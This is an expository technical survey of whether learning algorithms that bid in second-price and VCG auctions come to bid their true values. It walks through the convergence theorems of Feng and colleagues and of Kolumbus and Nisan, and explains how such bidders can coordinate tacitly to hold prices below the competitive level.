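# Learning bidders in truthful auctions: whether they come to bid their values, and what they do when they coordinate

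## Truthful auctions, learning bidders and what convergence means

A second-price auction is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, suggested that this rule might improve the allocation of goods while hurting sellers less than it first seems to. In the more familiar sealed-bid auction, the winner pays its own bid, so every bidder has to guess how far below its value it can safely bid. Under Vickrey's rule, bidders don't need to guess, because no bidder can do better than bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* recounts how the idea inspired auctions in online commerce and helped earn Vickrey a Nobel Prize.

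Software now places many of the bids in such markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) expect many online advertisers to take part in thousands of auctions a day, and note that bidding tools are common there. A learning bidder is a program that adjusts its bids according to the rewards that past bids earned. It isn't given the proof that truthful bidding (bidding one's own value) is best. It learns only from its record of wins, losses and payments, which may or may not favor truthful bidding.

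### Why bidding one's value is never worse

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and the highest competing bid is 7. A bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a profit of 3. Bids of 8 and 15 give the same profit, because the winner pays the highest competing bid. A bid of 5 loses and earns nothing. Now suppose the highest competing bid is 12. A bid of 10 loses and earns nothing, as do bids of 5, 8 and 11. A bid of 15 wins at a price of 12, for a loss of 2.

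In general, let $v$ be the bidder's value, $b$ its bid and $m$ the highest competing bid. Ties aside, its profit is $v-m$ if $b>m$ and zero if $b<m$. The bid therefore affects whether the bidder wins, but not the price it pays if it does. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats this separation between what a bidder influences and what it pays as the central device of mechanism design. The bidder does best by winning whenever $m$ is below $v$ and losing whenever $m$ is above it. Bidding $v$ achieves this for every $m$, so the bidder does not need to forecast its rivals' bids.

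A strategy is weakly dominant if it is never worse than any other, whatever the rivals do, and is sometimes better. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant in a second-price auction.

The guarantee covers one bidder in one auction. In a sequence of auctions, a bid today could change how rivals bid tomorrow, so a bidder might have reason to give up some profit now. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on datacentre networks, proves that bidding truthfully in each round remains weakly dominant if a bid in one round does not affect the distribution of later prices. Rivals that learn can easily violate that condition, because they adjust to what happened in earlier rounds, including the bidder's own bids. The guarantee also does not extend to groups. Two bidders who act together can sometimes do better than two truthful ones, at the seller's expense.

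### The VCG mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism carries the same idea over to sales of several items at once. Participants report what each possible allocation is worth to them. The mechanism picks the allocation $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. In the form that Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, set out, bidder $i$ pays

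$$p_i=\max_{a}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the highest total value the other bidders could get if bidder $i$ were absent. The second is the total value they get in the allocation the mechanism picks.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, A and B, and three bidders. The first bidder wants only A, which it values at 6, and the second wants only B, which it values at 5. The third values the pair at 9 and either item alone at 0. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second yields a total value of 11, more than the 9 from giving both to the third. Without the first bidder, the others could have reached a total of 9, with both items going to the third. They get 5 in the chosen allocation, so the first bidder pays the difference, 4. Without the second bidder, the others could again have reached 9, and they get 6, so the second pays 3. The third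 bidder's absence would not change the allocation, so it pays nothing.

With a single item, the formula reduces to Vickrey's rule. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 4. Without the first bidder, the others would get a total value of 7. With the first bidder present they get 0, so the winner pays the difference of 7, which is the second-highest bid. Without the second bidder, the others would still get 10, so the second bidder pays 0. The third bidder pays 0 for the same reason.

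Why this makes truth-telling dominant becomes visible on subtracting the payment from the bidder's value. What remains is

$$\sum_{j}v_j(a^*)-\max_a\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a),$$

the total value of the chosen allocation minus a quantity that bidder $i$'s report cannot touch. The bidder therefore wants the total (its own true value plus what the others report) to be as large as possible, and the mechanism already maximises exactly that total if the bidder reports honestly. VCG also works for a page of advertising slots with different click rates. The generalised second-price (GSP) auction, in which each winner of a slot pays the next bid down, resembles it and is not truthful.

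### What the losing bidder has at stake

Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant, so other bids can earn a bidder the same payoff. When an auction has a clear favourite, these ties occur mainly for the losing bidder. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and bids 1, while the runner-up, the bidder with the second-highest value, values it at 0.5. The runner-up loses and earns zero whether it bids 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 or 0. The seller's revenue changes with each of these bids, because the runner-up's bid is the price.

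A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. This auction has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including every row below.

| Bid of the bidder with value 1 | Bid of the bidder with value 0.5 | Winner's value | Price | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
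| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Only the first row is truthful. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) use these two values to illustrate equilibria like the one with bids of 0.9 and 0.8, where both bids lie between 0.5 and 1 and the seller gets more than under truthful play. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) calls the opposite kind "low-revenue equilibria", in which the favourite bids anything above the low value and the runner-up anything below it. The wrong bidder wins in the last row, which can happen only if the runner-up bids above its own value. Forbidding a program to overbid removes that row and the one with the 0.8 bid. It doesn't remove the low-revenue equilibria, as Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) point out in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing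 Agents*.

For the runner-up, a truthful bid does better than a lower one only when the favourite bids below 0.5. If the favourite bids 0.3, a runner-up who bids 0.5 wins and makes 0.2, while one who bids 0.1 gets nothing. In a one-off auction among strangers, that possibility is reason enough to bid 0.5, but a program that learns from outcomes gets a reason to do so only in rounds where the favourite actually bids that low.

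Some of the strongest general results about learning in games don't help here because they rely on strict dominance, where one action beats another whatever the rivals do. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learners, playing against each other, almost never end up using actions that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, cite a similar theorem for a narrower class. But every bid by the runner-up from 0 to 0.5 earns zero against a rival bid of 1, so none of these bids strictly dominates another, and elimination removes none of them.

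A small change in the setup can restore a strict incentive. Banchio and Skrzypacz give two bidders in a second-price auction the same value of 1 and a grid of allowed bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Against a rival bid of 0.05, a bid of 0.05 wins half the time and earns 0.475 on average, while a bid of 0.95 always wins and earns 0.95. Against any higher rival bid, 0.05 earns nothing and 0.95 earns something, so 0.95 strictly dominates 0.05. Once 0.05 is eliminated, 0.95 strictly dominates 0.10 as well, and so on up the grid until only 0.95 is left. Two learners in this setup face a much easier problem than two learners in a second-price auction with values 1 and 0.5.

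### How learning bidders choose their bids

After each auction, a learner with bandit feedback sees only the reward of the bid it placed, while a learner with full feedback also sees what every other bid would have earned. Full feedback generally speeds up learning, but it does little for a runner-up facing a favourite who bids 1, because every bid below 1 would have earned the same reward, zero.

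Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state and updates it after every step. Banchio and Skrzypacz use its simplest form, with no state at all, so that the program holds just one number $Q(b)$ for each allowed bid. After it bids $b$ and earns $r$, it sets

$$Q_{\text{new}}(b)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(b)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{b'}Q(b')\right].$$

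The learning rate $\alpha=0.05$ sets how much weight the newest experience gets, and the discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ sets how much weight future rewards get.

Suppose a bidder has value 1 and its highest estimate is 40, for a bid of 0.6. A profit of 0.4 in every round forever is worth $0.4/(1-0.99)=40$, so the estimate is equivalent to an expected profit of 0.4 a round. The bidder bids 0.6, wins, pays 0.4 and earns 0.6. Its new estimate is $0.95\times40+0.05\times(0.6+0.99\times40)$, or 40.01. If it had lost, the estimate would have dropped to 39.98. A single auction changes the estimate very little, which is one reason why Banchio and Skrzypacz let each run last a million rounds.

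When a bid loses, $r$ is zero whatever the bid was, so the update doesn't distinguish a losing bid of 0.5 from one of 0.1. Any ranking among the runner-up's bids that usually lose comes from the starting estimates, how often the program happened to try each bid, and the occasional round in which one of them won.

The formula updates the estimates, but the program also needs a rule for choosing bids. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it places a random bid with probability ε and otherwise the bid with the highest estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz start ε at 2.5 percent and let it decay exponentially, to about 0.3 percent after ten thousand rounds. They also set the initial estimates higher than any achievable reward ("optimistic" initialisation), so that the program tries each bid often enough to bring its inflated estimate down.

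When a bidder's value changes from auction to auction, each value needs its own list of estimates, which becomes unwieldy. A deep Q-network replaces the lists with a neural network that takes the state as input, here the bidder's current value, and returns an estimate for every bid. Feng and colleagues use one when they increase the number of possible values from ten to a hundred.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner finds the best policy in an environment with fixed rules. No such guarantee exists for several Q-learners at once, because each learner is part of the others' environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating rivals as a fixed part of the environment is correct exactly when they have stopped learning.

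Low-regret algorithms come out of a different tradition, with a different yardstick. Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single fixed bid would have earned in hindsight:

$$R_T=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(b_t).$$

Here $r_t(b)$ is the reward that bid $b$ would have brought in round $t$, and $b_t$ is the bid the learner placed. An algorithm is low-regret (usually called "no-regret" in the literature) if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights, the standard example, plays each bid with a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\times\text{accumulated reward})$, where $\eta$ is a step size. At $\eta=0.1$, a bid with 10 more accumulated reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be played.

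Low regret does not imply truthful bidding. A runner-up who bids 0.1 for a thousand rounds against a rival who bids 1 earns nothing. The best fixed bid in hindsight would also have earned nothing, so the regret is zero.

Most of the theorems about auctions concern a class that Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, named mean-based. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose average past reward is clearly below another's. To make "clearly" precise, let $\sigma_t(b)$ be the total reward that bid $b$ would have earned over the first $t$ rounds, and let $\theta_t$ be a threshold that shrinks to zero. The learner is mean-based if, whenever

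$$\sigma_t(b')-\sigma_t(b)>\theta_t\,t$$

for some other bid $b'$, it plays $b$ in the next round with probability at most $\theta_t$. With a threshold of 0.01, a bid that would have averaged 0.10 gets at most a 1 percent chance if some other bid would have averaged 0.12. Bids whose averages lie within 0.01 of the best one are under no restriction, and that includes bids that tie with it exactly. Feng and colleagues use a version for bidders whose values change, in which the learner keeps separate totals for each value.

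Durmann and Kleber prove that, under bandit feedback, the threshold cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. At that rate, a learner needs a hundred times as many rounds to make its threshold ten times smaller.

Braverman and colleagues show that common variants of multiplicative weights are mean-based, as are EXP3 (its counterpart for bandit feedback) and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the leading bid. But according to Nisan and Zerah, multiplicative weights is not mean-based when its step size declines over time, which is a natural choice when the number of auctions is unknown.

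Q-learning differs from this family because of the $\gamma$ term. A mean-based learner judges a bid by what it would have earned in the rounds played. A Q-learner also counts the payoff it expects from the situation the bid leads to. If its state records recent prices or bids, it can learn to pass up a gain now when taking it would reduce later payoffs. Nisan and Zerah give this as the reason Q-learners can hold prices up in simulated markets where learners in the class they study cannot.

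### What counts as convergence

The most demanding sense is last-iterate, or point-wise, convergence, in which each bidder bids its value in practically every round after some point. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for mean-based bidders who begin with a phase of random bids and whose values change from round to round.

A weaker sense of convergence concerns averages over time. If all bidders have low regret, the long-run distribution of their joint bids approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions where no bidder would gain on average by switching to one fixed bid. The individual bids need not settle. Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights against itself at rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. After two thousand steps the strategies have drifted far from that equilibrium, but the time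 average still converges. In auctions, the difficulty is instead that the set of coarse correlated equilibria is so large. It includes every row of the table above and any mixture of the rows, so a seller who knows that play approaches the set can infer very little about revenue.

Sellers and regulators may care less about bids than about two outcomes, whether the bidder who values the item most wins and whether the price equals the second-highest value. Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5. If the first bids 0.7 and the second bids truthfully, both outcomes are still right. If the second bids 0.2 and the first bids truthfully, the winner is the same but the seller loses 0.3. Kolumbus and Nisan report that when two multiplicative-weights bidders have these values, the higher-value bidder always wins apart from a short opening phase, but the average price is about 0.27, so an experimenter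 who checked only the winner would miss the seller's loss.

Simulations add a practical problem because they have to stop at some point. Banchio and Skrzypacz declare a run converged when each program's favourite bid has stayed the same for 1,000 rounds, and they discard the runs that fail this test (nearly all pass). The rule is reasonable, but a stable favourite bid need not mean that learning has finished. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) warns that algorithms may still be optimising their strategies while the prices they set look stable. Its simulations therefore run for a fixed number of steps, and the analysis uses the average strategies over the last 5,000. Either method has difficulty with a runner-up that earns zero from every losing bid, since its favourite bid can stay the same for a long time simply because the other losing bids earn no more or less.

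### Tacit coordination, joint rewards and messages

Tacit coordination, the weakest degree of coordination, means that learners with separate rewards and no communication hold their bids below the competitive level. Low bids alone therefore do not show a stronger form of coordination. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* applies the phrase "tacit collusion" to regret-minimising bidders in the second-price auction, whose play earns the seller less than truthful bids would.

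Two kinds of coordination seem worth separating. In the low-revenue case, the runner-up gives nothing up by bidding low, because it would lose anyway, and its low bid reduces the price the favourite pays. In the other case, a learner passes up an immediate gain because taking it would make later rounds worse. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that independent Q-learners in a repeated pricing game learn to sustain high prices and punish a competitor that undercuts them, without explicit communication. Nisan and Zerah put the resulting increase in profits at roughly 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

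Something similar is possible in principle in a repeated second-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz discuss bid rotation, in which bidders take turns to win. On their grid, two bidders with value 1 average 0.475 a round each if they alternate, with the one whose turn it isn't bidding 0.05, and 0.025 if both always bid 0.95. The second-price rule helps sustain rotation. The designated winner pays the other's bid, so it can bid 0.95 without paying more, which leaves the other almost nothing to gain by winning out of turn. Rotation requires some memory of whose turn it is, but the learners in that study keep no record of past auctions.

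A joint reward trains each bidder in a group on the group's summed profit, whereas an individual reward uses only the bidder's own profit. Under a joint reward, the runner-up is no longer indifferent to its bid. If the values are 1 and 0.5 and the favourite wins, the pair's summed profit is 1 minus the price, so the runner-up raises its reward from 0.5 to 1 by lowering its bid from 0.5 to 0. Economists use the term "ring" for a group of bidders who coordinate their bids to lower the price they pay. A joint reward gives bidders the same incentive without any agreement among them.

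It also matters whether one agent bids for the whole group or each member chooses its own bid and receives the summed profit. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the two are equivalent only for a central planner. Suppose two members both value the item at 1 and an outsider bids 0.6. The pair makes 0.4 if one member bids 1 and the other bids below 0.6. If both bid 1, the price is 1 and they make nothing; if both bid below 0.6, the outsider wins. A single agent can pick which member bids high, but with two separate learners, one has to learn to bid high and the other low, and the shared reward does not determine which does which.

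The third ingredient is explicit messages, in which bidders exchange statements about their values or intended bids before the auction. Programs can exchange messages while each earns only its own profit, in which case each may have reason to mislead the other. They can also share a reward without exchanging messages. Messages should matter most when values change from round to round, because a group that wants its highest-value member to win has to find out each time which member that is.

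## Proofs that learners reach truthful bids when values change

A runner-up that loses every auction never learns that bidding its value beats bidding less. If every bidder instead draws a new value before each auction, a bidder with a value of 0.5 can meet a rival with a value of 0.8 in one round and 0.3 in another. If it bids too low, it loses some auctions it should have won. Feng and colleagues proved that, in this setting, mean-based learners, which almost never choose a bid whose average past reward is clearly below another's, come to bid truthfully with high probability if they all start with a long enough period of random bidding.

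### The theorem

There are $n$ bidders, and values and bids both lie on a grid of $H$ levels, $1/H, 2/H, \dots, 1$. In each round, every bidder draws a new value from a distribution that stays the same over time and that no bidder needs to know. A random draw settles ties. For the first $T_0$ rounds, each bidder ignores its value and picks a bid uniformly at random. After that it follows a mean-based rule with threshold $\gamma_t$. In any later round $t$, whatever value a bidder has drawn, it bids that value with probability at least

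$$1-H\gamma_t-4\exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2T_0}{32n^2H^2}\right).$$

The symbol $\tau$ describes how widely the rivals' values vary. The highest value among a bidder's rivals must fall on each level of the grid with probability at least $\tau$. With two bidders, ten levels and uniform values, $\tau$ is 0.1.

The term $H\gamma_t$ accounts for occasional inferior bids, since a mean-based learner may still play each one with probability up to $\gamma_t$. This term shrinks to zero over time. The last term bounds the probability that learning goes wrong at some point. It depends on the length of the opening period and not on $t$, so waiting longer afterwards doesn't reduce it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every run ends in truthful bidding.

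It also has two conditions. The exponential must be at most 1/2, and $\gamma_t$ must be at most $\tau/(8nH)$ from round $T_0$ onwards.

### Why the truthful bid keeps its lead

In an example with two bidders and ten levels, one bidder has a value of 0.5 and its rival bids at random. Bidding 0.5 earns 0.1 a round on average. Bidding 0.4 earns 0.095, because the bidder sometimes loses a tie at 0.4 that would have been profitable to win. Bidding 0.6 also earns 0.095, because the bidder sometimes wins a tie at 0.6 and overpays. Bidding 0.1 earns only 0.02. In general, when rivals bid at random, the truthful bid earns on average at least $\tau/(nH)$ more a round than any other bid. In this example that minimum is 0.005, which is exactly how much less the bids of 0.4 and 0.6 earn.

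Over many rounds these small advantages add up to a lead in total reward. A Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of independent random terms strays far from its expected value. Here it shows that the lead after $t$ random rounds is at least $\tau t/(2nH)$, half of the guaranteed average, except with probability at most $\exp(-\tau^2t/(2n^2H^2))$. After 887,000 rounds of the example, the truthful bid leads any given alternative by at least 2,200, except with probability about 1 in 65,000.

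When the random period ends, the rivals start to learn, so a bidder is no longer guaranteed random competition. But if the rivals have learned to bid truthfully, their bids equal their values, which are random draws. With uniform values, these bids have exactly the same distribution as a random bidder's, so the averages of 0.1, 0.095 and 0.02 don't change. A bidder therefore learns to be truthful against truthful rivals, just as it does against random ones.

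The hard part of the proof is the period in between, when everyone is still learning. The proof uses the fact that truthful bidding is weakly dominant, so its lead cannot shrink in any round, whatever the rivals do. It also uses the fact that a mean-based learner favours the truthful bid as long as that lead exceeds $\gamma_t t$. A lead built up by one date therefore keeps nearly all bids truthful for some time afterwards. Because those bids are truthful, the lead continues to grow during that time, at no less than half the rate guaranteed for the opening period.

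Feng and colleagues make this precise by dividing the rounds after $T_0$ into blocks. At the end of block $k$, at round $T_k$, the lead should be at least $\tau T_k/(4nH)$. The next block lasts until the threshold $\gamma_t t$ could reach that lead, which takes until at least round $2T_k$ under the condition on $\gamma_t$. In the example, the proof has a lead of about 1,100 at the end of the opening period, and with $\gamma_t$ at its maximum of 0.000625, the threshold reaches 1,100 only at round 1.77 million. By then the lead has grown enough to cover the next block, and the argument repeats.

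Each block could still fail by chance. The probability of this is exponentially small in the length of the block by Azuma's inequality, which is similar to the Chernoff bound but applies to sums whose terms depend on what came before. Because each block ends at least twice as late as the one before, the failure probabilities fall quickly, and their sum over all blocks is at most $4\exp(-\tau^2T_0/(32n^2H^2))$, which is the last term of the theorem.

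This argument depends heavily on the second-price rule. The same paper proves that bidders in first-price auctions learn to bid about half their value, but only when there are two bidders with uniform values. Bidding half one's value can do worse than another bid in some rounds, so its lead can shrink. With ten levels, the proof then guarantees only that each block ends about 0.2 percent later than the last, instead of twice as late.

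### How long the opening period has to be

The condition on the exponential sets a minimum length for the random opening. The table gives this minimum for uniform values, along with the lengths at which the guarantee first becomes positive and at which it reaches 95 percent. The last two columns leave out $H\gamma_t$, which goes to zero in the long run.

| Bidders | Levels | $\tau$ | Condition holds | Guarantee above 0 | Guarantee of 95% |
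|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 887,000 | 1.77 million | 5.6 million |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 8.9 billion | 17.7 billion | 56 billion |
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 200 million | 400 million | 1.26 billion |

At 887,000 rounds the condition holds, but the theorem guarantees nothing, because the exponential is exactly 1/2 and 1 − 4 × 1/2 is negative.

A third bidder makes the opening 225 times longer because each bidder then gets little evidence about bids near the bottom of the grid. The higher of its two rivals' values is at the lowest level only 1 percent of the time. With ten bidders and ten levels, the minimum is about $2\times10^{23}$ rounds, which no advertising market will reach.

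The condition on $\gamma_t$ can be even more demanding. Durmann and Kleber prove that a version of multiplicative weights with full feedback is mean-based with a threshold of $\log(\sqrt{t}+5)/\sqrt{t}$, which falls below 0.000625, the maximum for two bidders and ten levels, only after about 240 million rounds. Under bandit feedback, the thresholds they prove for variants of ε-greedy and EXP3 shrink roughly as $t^{-1/4}$, and would take more than $10^{18}$ rounds to fall below that maximum. These are all worst-case guarantees, and actual learners may be much faster, so the theorem is poor evidence of how long learning takes, though it is good evidence of which way learning pushes the bids.

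### Several advertising slots

The argument carries over to VCG auctions for a page of advertising slots. Suppose the top slot gets 1 click per viewer and the second gets 0.6, and three advertisers value a click at 1, 0.7 and 0.4. If all three bid truthfully, the first advertiser takes the top slot and pays 0.52, which is 0.28 for the 0.4 extra clicks the second would otherwise get, plus 0.24 for the 0.6 clicks the third would otherwise get. The second advertiser pays 0.24.

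A bid that is slightly wrong may now cost a bidder only the difference between two neighbouring slots. Let $\rho$ be the smallest such difference in click rates, counting the step from the last slot to no slot at all. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.4. Feng and colleagues prove that each bidder is truthful with probability at least

$$1-H\gamma_t-4\exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2\rho^2T_0}{32n^2H^2}\right),$$

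provided there are fewer slots than bidders. With $k$ slots, $\tau$ now refers to the $k$-th highest rival value, which is what a truthful bidder has to beat to get any slot. The opening period grows with $1/\rho^2$, so these click rates make it 6.25 times longer, and slots with nearly equal click rates make it much longer than that. The paper doesn't simulate the VCG case.

### The simulations

Feng and colleagues simulated two bidders with uniform values in a second-price auction. In the first experiment, with ten levels, both bidders used an ε-greedy rule and kept separate estimates for each value. Their rate of random bidding fell from 100 percent to 5 percent over 50,000 episodes of 100 auctions each. When the experimenters then switched off the random bids, both bidders bid exactly their values.

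This experiment shows that truthful bidding can emerge outside the theorem's conditions. Random bidding faded out gradually instead of ending at a fixed date, and at the 5 percent floor each inferior bid still had a probability of 0.005, eight times the permitted 0.000625. The experiment gives little support to the paper's claim that convergence is much quicker than the theory would predict, because its schedule covers 5 million auctions, close to the 5.6 million that give a 95 percent guarantee.

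The second experiment is better evidence that learners can reach truthful bids quickly. Two deep Q-networks, choosing among 100 bids, trained for 400,000 steps, with the rate of random bidding falling from 100 percent to 2 percent over the first half. They also ended up bidding their values. The theorem, which doesn't cover deep Q-networks, would require an opening period of 8.9 billion rounds for that grid. These learners count future rewards, but that mattered little here because each network received only its current value as input, and its bid had no effect on the next value it drew.

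In a variant, each network also received its previous value, its previous bid and the previous outcome. Such memory could in principle support coordination like bid rotation, but the bids were still approximately truthful. All the second-price experiments had only two bidders, and every learner started with completely random bids, so the experiments don't show what happens without a random start.

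### Which assumptions matter

Bad equilibria can exist even when bidders draw new values each round. Feng and colleagues mention one where one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, regardless of their values. The loser again cannot gain by bidding higher, so if two learners started there, truthful bidding would not build up a lead for either. The random opening prevents this by giving truthful bidding a lead before the learners can form any other habit.

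Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, point out this reliance on the opening period. They adapt the division into blocks to first-price auctions with fixed values, and their proof doesn't need random bidding at the start. It relies on learners discarding bids one by one, starting with the lowest. When three or more bidders share the highest value, learning converges to equilibrium. When two share it, they play the equilibrium in nearly all rounds, but their strategies may never settle. When only one bidder has the highest value, learning may not converge at all. Learners in a second-price auction where values are redrawn each round can't eliminate bids this way, because losing bids all earn the same payoff.

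This proof needs fresh values as well as a random opening. With values fixed at 1 and 0.5, the runner-up's truthful bid would still gain a lead during the opening. But that lead would stop growing once the favourite always bid above 0.5, while $\gamma_t t$ would keep rising and eventually exceed it. The mean-based property would then no longer ensure that the runner-up bids truthfully. Kolumbus and Nisan study fixed values without a random opening and find that the runner-up ends up underbidding.

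**Every rival value possible.** I think the result depends heavily on the requirement that $\tau$ be positive, though it can look like a technicality.

Suppose one bidder's values always lie between 0.6 and 1 and the other's between 0.1 and 0.5. Both draw new values every round, but once the stronger bidder is truthful, the weaker one loses with any bid up to its value, just as the lower-value bidder does when values are fixed. New values help bidders learn to be truthful only to the extent that their ranges overlap.

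The values must also be drawn independently of what happened before. In *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values* (2026), winning an item affects what later items are worth to the bidder, so bidding the current item's value may not be best. One algorithm in the paper starts by bidding the maximal value instead of bidding at random. Over $N$ episodes, this phase takes a number of episodes proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, and the algorithm's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

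**Profit as the only aim.** Many advertisers also have a budget or a target return on their spending. A bidder that can't afford every auction it would win at its true value does better by skipping those where the price is close to that value. The usual method, called pacing, multiplies every value by the same factor and adjusts that factor over time.

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study such bidders in second-price auctions with fresh values in every round. They prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee low regret to all bidders while respecting their budgets or targets, even if a platform coordinates the factors. The result assumes that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria. The proof shows that a bidder whose factor fluctuates a lot must have high regret. If all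 bidders had low regret, their factors would therefore be stable, and one could read off an equilibrium that is known to be hard to compute.

The problem arises in their simulations with just three bidders. Under two common families of pacing algorithms, the pacing factors cycle and every bidder's regret grows in proportion to the number of auctions. Bidders can still converge in some markets, but drawing new values each round no longer guarantees convergence when a single budget covers all the rounds.

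### Newer results for first-price auctions

Two papers from late 2026 study learners who draw new private values each round in first-price auctions, the format Google's ad exchange switched to in 2019. The learners follow a gradient, shifting their bids in the direction that raises expected profit.

In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) try to explain why gradient learners reliably end up near the equilibrium in simulations, even though low regret alone would allow outcomes far from it. They define a narrower set of outcomes, based on the adjustments that gradient learners can make, and compute its size. In many cases this set shrinks towards the equilibrium as the bid grid gets finer, even for some value distributions where the set of low-regret outcomes stays large. There is still no full proof of convergence.

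Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove convergence without a random opening. The bidders may start from any continuous strategy that never bids above value and never bids less for a higher value. With two bidders, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially; with $n\geq3$, it shrinks like $t^{-1/(n-2)}$. The proof requires all bidders to share a single strategy and update it together. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when bidders learn independently.

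In a first-price auction with identical bidders, a proof can assume that the bidders share a strategy without excluding any equilibria, because the only equilibrium is symmetric. In a second-price auction, the same assumption would exclude the equilibrium where one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, because it requires two different strategies.

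## Proofs that the losing bidder can stay below its value

If the same bidder has the higher value in every auction, the other may never learn to bid truthfully. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two bidders who use multiplicative weights in a second-price auction. Their proof doesn't need the long random opening that the proof for changing values needs. The bidder with the higher value ends up winning almost every auction and pays, on average, less than the other bidder's value.

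### The theorem and its proof

The favourite has value $v$ and the runner-up has a lower value $w$. Bids lie on a grid, and neither program can bid above its value. After every auction, each program learns what each of its possible bids would have earned. Both start with equal weight on every bid. Over time, the favourite's bids become uniform over the part of the grid above $w$, up to $v$. The runner-up keeps using every bid from 0 to $w$, and each bid ends up at least as likely as any lower one. Since the runner-up's bid is the price, the average price stays strictly below $w$.

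For example, if the two values are 1 and 0.5 and bids are multiples of 0.1, the runner-up has six possible bids, from 0 to 0.5. A bid of 0.5 earns at least as much as any other in every round, so the probability that the runner-up bids 0.5 never falls below its initial 1/6.

This is enough for the favourite to learn to bid above 0.5. Whenever the runner-up bids 0.5, the favourite would earn 0.5 from a bid of 0.6 and nothing from a bid of 0.4. In all other rounds, 0.6 does at least as well as 0.4. The total earnings from bidding 0.6 therefore pull ahead of those from bidding 0.4 by at least 1/12 a round on average. At a step size of 0.01, the odds of bidding 0.4 rather than 0.6 halve at least once every 830 rounds or so. Because these odds shrink geometrically, the expected number of times the favourite bids below 0.5 is finite, however long the auctions continue.

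The runner-up can learn only from those rounds. When the favourite bids 0.6 or more, all six of the runner-up's bids earn zero, and multiplicative weights leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The truthful bid becomes somewhat more likely than the others early on, but its lead then stops growing, so the other bids' probabilities do not tend to zero.

The favourite's bids don't settle on its value either. Bids from 0.6 to 1 all win at the same price, so they always have equal weight. This doesn't affect the seller, because the favourite's bid doesn't set the price.

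### How low the price goes

The simulated average price of about 0.27 for these values is close to the lowest that the theorem allows. The average price would be 0.25 if the runner-up spread its bids evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the runner-up evidently learned very little from the opening rounds.

The result doesn't depend much on the algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan measured average prices over sequences of 50,000 auctions and got 0.271 and 0.270 for two versions of multiplicative weights, 0.26 for follow-the-perturbed-leader, and 0.256 for a variant that gives recent rounds more weight. Follow-the-perturbed-leader was much less predictable, with a spread of 0.11 around its average, compared with 0.005 or less for multiplicative weights.

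For mean-based learners in general, Kolumbus and Nisan prove only that if two such learners with low regret settle into a stable long-run distribution of bids, the bidder with the higher value always wins. This is because mean-based learners drop any bid that is weakly dominated against the bids their rival still uses. If the favourite sometimes lost with a bid of 0.3, a bid of 0.6 would be better in those rounds and no worse in others, so the favourite would drop 0.3. But once the favourite always bids above 0.5, all of the runner-up's bids do equally well against the bids that remain, so the result doesn't determine the price the winner pays.

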